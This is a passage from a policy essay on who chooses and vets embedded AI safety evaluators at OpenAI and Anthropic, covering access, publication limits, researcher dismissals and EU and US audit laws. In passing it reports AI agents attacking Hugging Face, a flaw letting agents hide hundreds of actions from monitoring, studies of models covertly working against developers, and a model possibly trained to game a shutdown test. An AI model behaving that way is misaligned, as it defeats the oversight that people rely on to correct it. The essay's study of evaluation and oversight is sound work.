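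Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It cited the urgency of the work and said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. For now, the overseen party chooses and pays the evaluator, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The researchers' open letter of 18 September asked that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture seems not to meet that condition, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to corporate customers. When NPR asked about this conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the conflict.

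Accenture is large enough to survive losing the evaluation contract, which a small nonprofit might not be, but a harsh report could also put its other business with Anthropic at risk. That doesn't mean Faculty's staff will be lenient. The arrangement isn't exclusive. Anthropic said it would announce further evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to use their own money.

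OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table sets out what each organisation is to do, alongside Faculty's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty at Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards | Access and reporting rules unsettled at the announcement |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees selected by OpenAI |
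| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of its monitoring is planned | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough | Models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse the inside of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

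In 2027 Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae. That may be one of the more revealing assessments, since a developer can run excellent tests and then release the model regardless of the results.

METR's place on the list is the best evidence that OpenAI doesn't exclude organisations just for being critical. In August METR had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought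 Goodfire's assessment looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

### Which individuals get in

Mother Jones reported that "in many cases" OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. The magazine didn't identify the teams, quote a clause, or mention any grounds for refusal, deadline or appeal. If nobody can join a team without OpenAI's approval, this is a consent rule that gives the company a veto over individuals, and OpenAI could keep somebody out by not answering.

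The power to refuse individual evaluators resembles a state's right to refuse an IAEA inspector, but the overseer has less protection. The IAEA can refer repeated refusals to its Board of Governors. If OpenAI kept refusing an evaluation organization's staff, the organization could complain publicly or leave the project, but it might lose future access either way.

Anthropic has said more about which organisations qualify than about how it vets their staff. It isn't publicly clear who picks the Faculty employees or whether Anthropic can refuse one. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed the White House accord in September, which includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is one page long (CNBC, 2026) and gives no clear instructions for conducting the reviews, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do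 not appear to have public rules on approving individual evaluators.

Conflict-of-interest rules for individual evaluators are also at an early stage. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported a proposed bar on working at two developers at once. This is looser than a cooling-off period, since an evaluator could leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. A senior American bank examiner generally has to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined.

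A long cooling-off period would be hard to staff in such a small field. Suppose evaluators spend four months at one developer and must then wait a year before starting at a rival. Each is inside a company for four months out of every 16, so keeping 12 in place at all times takes 48 people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. The evaluators could do other work while they waited, but METR could hardly run such a rotation alone.

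A ban on working for several developers at once could also affect Accenture, which expects to do so. If the ban applied to individuals, Accenture could send different people to each company and keep the teams apart. If it applied to organisations, each developer would need its own evaluator, which would make it harder to compare developers.

METR has its own conflict-of-interest policy, which it says balances "required skills and potential bias". It has disclosed personal ties, and it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. A developer could therefore plausibly cite a conflict of interest to refuse a METR researcher, even if its real objection was to the researcher's last report.

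### What the evaluators may see

According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company gives evaluators access to internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs". These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Its team of six gets relevant code and datasets, and results from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good performance. The results come with the rewards and the available records of the model's reasoning. The team can also query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This material is valuable for Apollo's task because the team might learn from the records, for example, that rewards rose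 whenever a model hid a mistake, even if the finished model behaved well in tests.

OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is less useful when a document is both secret and damaging, since OpenAI could honestly cite the secrecy. A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk, and that this can lead to arguments.

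Apollo would like more access. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, it argues that a fully independent evaluator needs an employee's level of access, with all the relevant data and records, in case a developer tries to hide unfavourable information. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, gave the example of a developer that might have trained a model to do well on a test of how it responds to being shut down. An evaluator who sees only the good score can't tell whether the model is safe in general or has only learned to pass that test.

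METR has more freedom over its methods, but OpenAI's announcement limits the first phase to one selected run and "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that independent researchers would ideally have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. The largest run is a sensible place to start, though METR won't find a problem that arose only in a smaller run.

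### Whom they may talk to

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look, which is hard to learn from documents alone. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She said only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

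At OpenAI, Apollo may speak to employees the company has approved in advance, and it can suggest people to add. If an employee who hasn't been approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI must also handle follow-up questions about confidential matters, according to Infobae. OpenAI said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

There are fair reasons for such a list. Without one, an evaluator could take up a lot of staff time or ask a junior engineer about projects unrelated to the assessment. Someone should probably coordinate the interviews. But if OpenAI must be involved, it also learns which employee wanted to talk. An engineer worried about a safety test might not want managers to know, and those with the most serious worries may be the least likely to use the official route.

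OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting a small number of conversations go unreported, on condition that the evaluator keeps any technical secrets confidential. The company would have to trust the evaluator more, which is easier if it has already vetted them.

### What they may publish

Apollo plans two reports, one on training and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors would catch subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can assess them, according to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo will also list questions it couldn't assess.

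Apollo can't freely publish what it learns in conversation with employees. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo has two ways to publish that:

1. It can establish the fact independently, for example from system logs.
2. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal confirmation that the statement is true.

If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from casual remarks by people who misunderstood what happened, and gives readers more reliable information than gossip. But Apollo presumably can't reveal the engineer's claim itself, so readers might learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something about monitoring without knowing whether it was a weekend-long gap or a minor settings change.

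Even so, Apollo's terms are better than those of an exercise OpenAI held from 21 July to 11 August with METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

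Developers also controlled disclosure in an earlier comparison of several companies. According to *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, which then approved the non-public information METR could disclose. This probably made it easier to persuade companies to take part, but it also meant METR might know something important about a participant and be unable to publish it.

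A developer can influence a report without changing its conclusions. RBC-Ukraine, summarising reporting by Reuters, said OpenAI's handling of the August report on the Hugging Face attack changed its structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. That is reassuring, but the change in emphasis still matters because many readers of a long technical report notice little else.

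Anthropic's position on publication changed during the autumn. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic said the two people's account did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms.

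Anthropic effectively puts new evaluators on probation, explaining that they first have to learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. A newcomer could misread a result or accidentally publish a dangerous detail. But its early reports also influence whether Anthropic gives it more freedom, so it has a reason to soften its criticism. A right to comment would let Anthropic correct mistakes without creating that incentive, because the evaluator could publish the correction and keep its own conclusion.

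OpenAI told Reuters it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But Reuters also saw an existing contract with a clause that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. How much a developer can block under such a clause depends largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

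### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them linked the dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

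Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied doing. Wang said the remaining staff would learn from the dismissals that they could be fired too if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

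OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also mentioned a significant breach of trust beyond what they had described in an open letter. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that the researchers were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

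Outsiders can't tell who is right. Employers have ordinary reasons to keep personnel matters private, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't properly publish. The three researchers have an obvious interest in being believed, though Korbak's and Balesni's accounts are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict in detail if they are false. Korbak may also have sincerely thought METR needed certain information, while OpenAI sincerely thought he had no permission to share it.

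Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later, which counts against that fear, although its scope was smaller than METR had wanted.

Whatever their reason, the dismissals could make other employees less willing to help evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Even an evaluator who passes every check and works in the company's offices will learn less if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving employees written rules, with examples, on what they may tell evaluators. Clear rules would also protect the company, because an employee who leaked secrets could no longer claim to have misunderstood what was allowed.

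### How little time SecureBio had

A tight deadline can limit an evaluation even if the developer approves every evaluator and answers every question. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, but SecureBio got only four and reduced the scope of its work, according to NPR. Four days is at most a fifth of the time often necessary under AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

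SecureBio had longer, about 15 working days, to test a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October, got updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

The extra time seems to have been useful. SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's separate filtering systems off and found that the model itself rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer of protection. Even a short test can find something important, since SecureBio noticed the problem within a week, but with only four days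 in total it might not have been able to test the repair.

Short deadlines affect thorough evaluators more than superficial ones. A careful evaluator might need ten days to find a flaw, while a careless one might stop looking after three. If both have four days, neither finds it, and the developer loses nothing by admitting the careful one. By setting a short deadline, a developer can therefore get part of the benefit of a veto without refusing anyone. There is no public evidence that OpenAI shortened SecureBio's test for this reason, and developers' hurry to release models is enough to explain it.

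### The case for letting developers vet evaluators

The strongest reason for vetting evaluators is that they may work with dangerous systems. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Evaluators also sometimes need versions without safeguards. SecureBio, for example, tested an unreleased variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards. Almost anyone, including people who distrust OpenAI, would want background checks on the people with access to that variant.

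Commercial secrets are a weaker but legitimate reason. An evaluator who learns why a training run succeeded can't forget it before visiting a competitor, even after signing a confidentiality agreement. Reuters noted that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings, so OpenAI and Anthropic have a lot to lose. California is also suing OpenAI over what the attorney general called a loss of control of its AI systems, according to ITPro. OpenAI's lawyers might reasonably worry about a careless sentence in an evaluator's report, though the lawsuit also gives the public a reason to want that report uncensored.

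Developers can also object to evaluators' own ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. OpenAI might still reasonably prefer that a researcher whose partner works at Anthropic not read its training code.

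Embedded evaluation is new, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both noted that it has no agreed standards yet. It is sensible to start with narrow access and widen it if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships, and Apollo called its own project an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

These arguments better support checking each person's background and conflicts of interest than a right to refuse people without explanation. Other measures can protect some of the same secrets. In the summer exercise, for example, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who was escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers still found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production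 safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

Escorts and locked-down devices make it harder to copy files, but they can't stop an evaluator from remembering an idea. A developer would still need some way to exclude evaluators with close links to a rival's research team. It could use a written conflict-of-interest rule that applied equally to lenient and strict evaluators.

### What critics object to

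Many of the critics start from the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Korbak called that promise an overstatement that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly, and argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors aren't "hired to do a specific job". Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, in a sense replied to such criticism when she wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools the company's researchers use.

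Korbak is right that the agreements fall short of the pledge. An OpenAI employee can presumably read Slack and speak to a colleague without asking for approval. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, but he was glad the agreements existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. Both of his judgments seem fair. Even without access to Slack, Apollo could learn things from training records that a test of the finished model would never reveal.

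Another objection is that the developer makes too many of the decisions. Mother Jones argued that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI wouldn't have the final say on much of the content or set different terms for each evaluator. (The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Different terms aren't suspicious in themselves, because interpreting a model's internals and reviewing release decisions require different access, but they make the evaluators' findings harder to compare. If Transluce found a serious problem and Apollo didn't, readers would have to work out whether Apollo had looked in the wrong place or OpenAI had denied it the access it needed.

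Evaluators' need for income adds to the imbalance. METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, so it can now more easily afford to turn down bad terms. It took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Other evaluators may have fewer options. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on whether an evaluator loses its business after an unfavourable report.

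### Has a developer refused anyone for being strict?

No AI developer is publicly known to have refused a named evaluator for being too strict. OpenAI's choice of METR suggests that an organisation doesn't automatically lose access for writing a critical report. The concern about personnel approval is therefore based on what developers could do, and on what governments and audited companies have done with similar powers.

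OpenAI's refusal of a particular member of an evaluator's team could easily stay hidden. The evaluator might mention a possible team member in a call, sense that OpenAI was reluctant, and formally propose someone else, leaving no refusal to record. Even after a formal refusal, the evaluator might stay silent because it was bound by a confidentiality clause, wanted to spare its colleague embarrassment, or hoped to be invited again. The colleague might never learn the reason. If the colleague had both a tie to a competitor and a past report that irritated the manager who refused them, even OpenAI might have trouble saying which was the reason.

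Choices between organisations are just as hard to interpret. Redwood Research worked with METR on both the summer exercise and the Hugging Face investigation, but it isn't one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November announcement. OpenAI may not have invited it, or Redwood may have been busy, disliked the terms or be taking part later. OpenAI described the four agreements as a first phase and said it would continue to work with multiple outside groups. Nothing public indicates that OpenAI rejected Redwood for being strict, though the announcement would have looked the same if it had.

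Apollo could provide some of the missing information. According to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If that includes how the six members of its team were chosen, Apollo could report whether OpenAI rejected anyone, without naming them.

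## Laws and proposals on who chooses AI evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic admit evaluators under private contracts, which the companies largely write themselves. Legislators have begun to add public rules. The European Commission can already appoint its own experts to examine a model, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, although the developer will choose the auditor. The selection rules in these laws don't expressly give developers a right to reject a named person, but most don't forbid developers from obtaining that right by contract.

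### Experts appointed by the European Commission

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it evaluate a model if the developer hasn't supplied enough information to judge compliance with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel (ai-act-law.eu). The article has applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*).

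The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to evaluate the model and can request access to it, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Panel members may not work for a provider of such models or have a contract with one during their term, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, so they have little reason to soften a report to please a developer.

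Article 92 doesn't let the developer reject an expert. It leaves how experts are selected to implementing rules, where a procedure for objections would belong. A developer that knew of a conflict of interest could presumably tell the Commission, which would decide how to respond, much as an American banking agency does when a bank complains about an examiner. Because the Commission can also fine the developer, the developer might reasonably want someone else to rule on whether an expert is biased.

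The EU rule is the strongest passed so far, but it lets the Commission investigate particular models and doesn't provide for routine inspection. It doesn't put anyone inside a developer during training, and the Commission might use it rarely.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

California, New York and Illinois all have laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit requirement in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, these developers must hire a third party every year to check whether they have published and followed a safety framework and met related duties. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the models.

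The developer selects the auditor and may pay it, but payment can't depend on the audit's results. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the ban covers an auditor that has other business with the developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic.

The Act doesn't specify who picks the individual auditors. The audit firm would normally choose them, but a developer could ask for a right of approval in the contract, and the audit provisions don't forbid one. The developer may also impose "security protocols" on the auditor. The Act's examples include limits on taking notes and a requirement to read documents on the developer's premises, but the list is open-ended, and a developer could argue that approving each person also counts as a security protocol. A developer that rejected every competent person would probably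 break the law, because the auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, but rejecting only the two strictest candidates might be legal.

The audit report must list everyone who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days, with any redactions needed to protect, for example, trade secrets or security. If one person signs a critical report in 2028 and somebody else signs in 2029, readers can see the change and ask about it. But the developer doesn't have to explain it, and anybody it rejected before the first audit would never be listed. Illinois could easily fix this by requiring the report to state how many proposed team members the developer rejected.

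### California's designated and registered auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the first law, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), which assess the risks of AI systems. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and an IVO can charge the company it assesses a market rate.

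SB 813 has no rule on choosing or rejecting individuals, but the agency must consider whether an IVO reaches its conclusions free from the assessed party's control, "including, as appropriate, through contractual safeguards". The agency could therefore refuse to designate an organisation whose contracts let a developer veto its staff without giving a reason. That would probably not need a new law.

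Developers will also have some influence over who qualifies. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what an evaluator has to understand and protect, but they could press for a security requirement so expensive that only large consulting firms could meet it. That would exclude small nonprofits without rejecting any of them by name.

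The second law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the audit firm chooses the individual auditors, but it can't assign anyone who worked for the audited company on the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. Auditors also can't seek a job with the company during the audit. Earlier versions also barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards, but the final version dropped that rule, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient.

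AB 1405 sets up a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. A developer's employees can use it if an auditor leaks secrets or behaves badly, which gives them a remedy without a veto over who the auditor is. A developer could also threaten a strict auditor with a complaint, but the agency must notify the auditor and let it respond before removing it from the register.

The auditor's report must also describe any material gaps in the auditor's access. This is useful because a developer that can't reject an auditor can still weaken the audit by withholding files. But AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, so the public may never see it.

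These laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to use them. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) that the state had not yet enacted a requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts.

### Federal plans and the White House accord

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As the California committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year. The center would set conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke licences. Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to unredacted documents, staff and records, which is more access than most evaluators at OpenAI have now. But each developer would still choose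 its IVO from the licensed ones, and the committee's summary mentions no rule on rejecting individuals.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. It also specifies so little about the reviews that a company could probably comply by choosing and paying an outside auditor and approving each member of the audit team.

| Rule | Status | Who selects the organisation | Who selects the individuals | May the developer object? | Who decides |
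|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Applies since August 2026 | Commission | Commission | No right in the article | Commission, presumably |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Developer | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Developer, if it wants an IVO; the state designates IVOs | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Silent; the developer in practice | Audit firm | Silent | Silent, except on misconduct |
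| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Developer in practice | No clear rule | No clear rule | No clear rule |

None of the rules in the table creates a right to object, so none lists grounds for an objection. Where the law doesn't address objections, any right to object depends on the contract, and a developer that can choose between several auditors has a stronger position when negotiating the contract's terms.

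### Licensing evaluators

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, wants governments to designate qualified IVOs. In 2026 Anthropic proposed exploring a licensing system, according to the California committee. Even in a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology industry groups argued that auditors should hold credentials, have a duty of confidentiality and face consequences for misconduct.

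Licensing evaluators would address some of developers' reasons for wanting a veto. If an evaluator could lose its licence for leaking a secret, a developer would have less need to judge each person's character. But a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed organisation. Suppose ten organisations would find a certain problem with probabilities evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0, and licensing excludes the four below 0.5. The average probability rises from 0.55 to 0.75, but if the developer picks the most lenient organisation left, the chance of finding the problem is only 0.5.

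Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have made a certificate worth a lot of money and given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

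Anthropic's proposal would also let evaluators publish their concerns, including about the developer's conduct during the review, but they would have to protect confidential information. An evaluator could then disclose that the developer had rejected one of its staff. This gives evaluators more freedom than Anthropic's position in October, when it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

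### Letting a fund choose and pay

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. The plan would also rotate assessors who work with a single company and provide a protected channel for reporting interference.

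The plan resembles the system tested in Gujarat, but without the repeat measurements. It would greatly reduce the incentive to please a developer. But a developer that disliked the fund's choices could threaten to stop contributing, unless the payments were compulsory or committed years ahead. The plan also doesn't address whether a developer could reject a named assessor. If so, the developer would still have a say in who carried out the assessment, even though the fund chose the organisation.

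Assessors could use the protected channel to report quiet refusals, such as a phone call from the developer suggesting that someone else might be a better fit. That would work only if someone investigated the reports. According to Freedom to Tinker, Deb Raji, a researcher with experience as an AI auditor, has listed lack of protection against retaliation as one of the barriers auditors face.

### What evaluators ask for

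Evaluators have concentrated on access and independence rather than on who approves their staff. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedding would limit the harm from a veto, because they call for several organisations in each company. Suppose three teams independently look for the same flaw, and each has a 50% chance of finding it. The chance that all three miss it is 12.5%. If the developer rejects one team's best member and cuts that team's chance of finding the flaw to 30%, the chance that all three miss it rises only to 17.5%. If the developer does the same to all three teams, it rises to 34.3%. Having several organisations therefore helps much less if the developer approves the staff of every one, or if the organisations study different questions, as the four at OpenAI do.

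The voluntary standard AEF-1 suggests 20 business days, which would also give an evaluator time to replace a rejected colleague and still do useful work.

The employee-level access that Apollo Research wants would make it harder for a developer to accept an individual evaluator and then withhold the relevant files. Apollo also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated, which addresses the conflict of interest without giving the developer a veto. But the developer has to trust Apollo to apply its own rule, and might reasonably want someone else to check.

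### A possible clause on objections

A law or a standard contract could give developers a limited right to object. Several parts of the following clause come from inspection treaties, especially the Chemical Weapons Convention.

1. A neutral body vets evaluators and keeps a pool of them, grouped by specialism.
2. When someone joins the pool, each developer has five business days to object. Silence counts as acceptance.
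3. An objection must rest on a listed ground, such as evidence of a security risk, recent work for a competitor, a financial interest or a past breach of confidentiality.
4. Each year a developer may also reject one person in every ten in a specialism without giving a reason.
5. Nobody may object once the body has announced an assessment, unless new evidence of a security risk appears.
6. The neutral body rules on objections within five business days.
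7. If it removes someone from an assessment, it supplies a replacement of equal expertise.
8. Each year it publishes the number of people each developer rejected, by ground and specialism.

The pool prevents a developer from working only with organisations it likes, provided that the neutral body makes the assignments. It also moves background checks to a time when no model is waiting for release. The main drawback is that developers see all the names and can look for the strict ones, so the pool needs to be large. If strictness is evenly spread from almost 0 to 1, striking the two strictest people lowers average strictness by about 5% in a pool of 40 and 18% in a pool of ten. After accepting someone, a developer might still leave that person without an account for weeks. The body could prevent this by requiring developers to set up accounts when people join the pool.

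A short deadline stops a developer from blocking an evaluator by not replying. Five days may be too few to investigate someone's links to a foreign intelligence service, so the neutral body would have to do most of that work before it sent the developer the evaluator's name. A developer that missed the deadline could still stall by delaying the evaluator's laptop, pass or training. The best remedy is to add any lost time to the assessment and, for a test before release, to delay the release until the assessment is finished.

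If a developer can object to an evaluator only on listed grounds, it can't object to the person's past findings or opinions, but it also can't raise some genuine worries, such as a suspicion it can't yet prove. Ties to AI companies are so common that a developer could cite those of strict evaluators and ignore those of lenient ones. The neutral body should therefore apply the conflict rules to everyone itself, before any developer sees the names. If the body finds a tie too remote to matter, a developer might still withhold certain files from that evaluator as commercially sensitive. The developer should then have to withhold them from anyone with a similar tie.

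Objections without a reason are for suspicions a developer can't prove or explain. The cap stops the developer from using them to exclude everyone in the pool. It applies to each specialism because a developer could otherwise use all its objections on, say, the three people who understand how models might help to make a virus. In a specialism with fewer than ten people, the developer couldn't object without giving a reason, and would have to take a genuine suspicion to the neutral body with whatever evidence it had. A developer that had used up its objections could still decide that an unwelcome evaluator had no need to know about the most important system. To prevent this, the contract should fix the access for each role before the developer learns who will fill it.

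The ban on late objections matters most when the developer already knows what the evaluators will look for. It also creates a security risk, because evidence that someone is a spy could emerge just before a visit. The exception for new evidence lets the developer suspend that person's access at once while the neutral body decides, perhaps within two days, and the rest of the team would continue working. A developer could also make a specialist useless by changing the scope at the last minute, such as by moving the biology tests to a later phase, so the scope should be fixed at the announcement too.

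A neutral decision-maker stops the developer from judging its own objection. But the developer would have to show sensitive evidence to one more group, and a dispute would take up to a week. A government office could do the job, but a government that wanted its AI companies to win a race might favour them, and one in a dispute with a company might be biased against it. A panel with members from several organisations might be harder to influence. A developer that lost its case might admit the evaluator but insist on an escort whose presence discouraged employees from talking, so the same panel should also hear complaints about access.

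If a developer rejects an evaluator, an equally skilled substitute keeps the assessment from losing the skill it most needs. This is expensive because the pool must contain at least two people for every important task. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, ten full-time substitutes would cost $5 million, about half of what the smallest contributor would pay under Koivula and Tlaie's plan. Employing substitutes part-time could reduce that. If no equally skilled substitute exists, the developer should lose the right to object without giving a reason. The developer might give the substitute less time to read the files, so the clause should add the days needed to catch up.

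Published counts would show whether a developer rejected far more people than other developers, or mostly rejected people in one specialism. If the numbers were small, readers might be able to work out who had been rejected, as with counts of refused IAEA inspectors, so the body might have to combine several years or leave out the specialism. Publication would also give developers a reason to object informally, or to accept people and then refuse them documents. The body should therefore ask evaluators in confidence about names they had withdrawn under pressure, and publish how often each developer refused files and interviews.

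Even with these additions, a developer could give every role little access. It could not single out strict evaluators this way, but the assessment might still miss a serious problem. Only a minimum access requirement, such as the Illinois rule on reasonably necessary materials, would prevent the developer from setting access too low.

### Who should decide who enters

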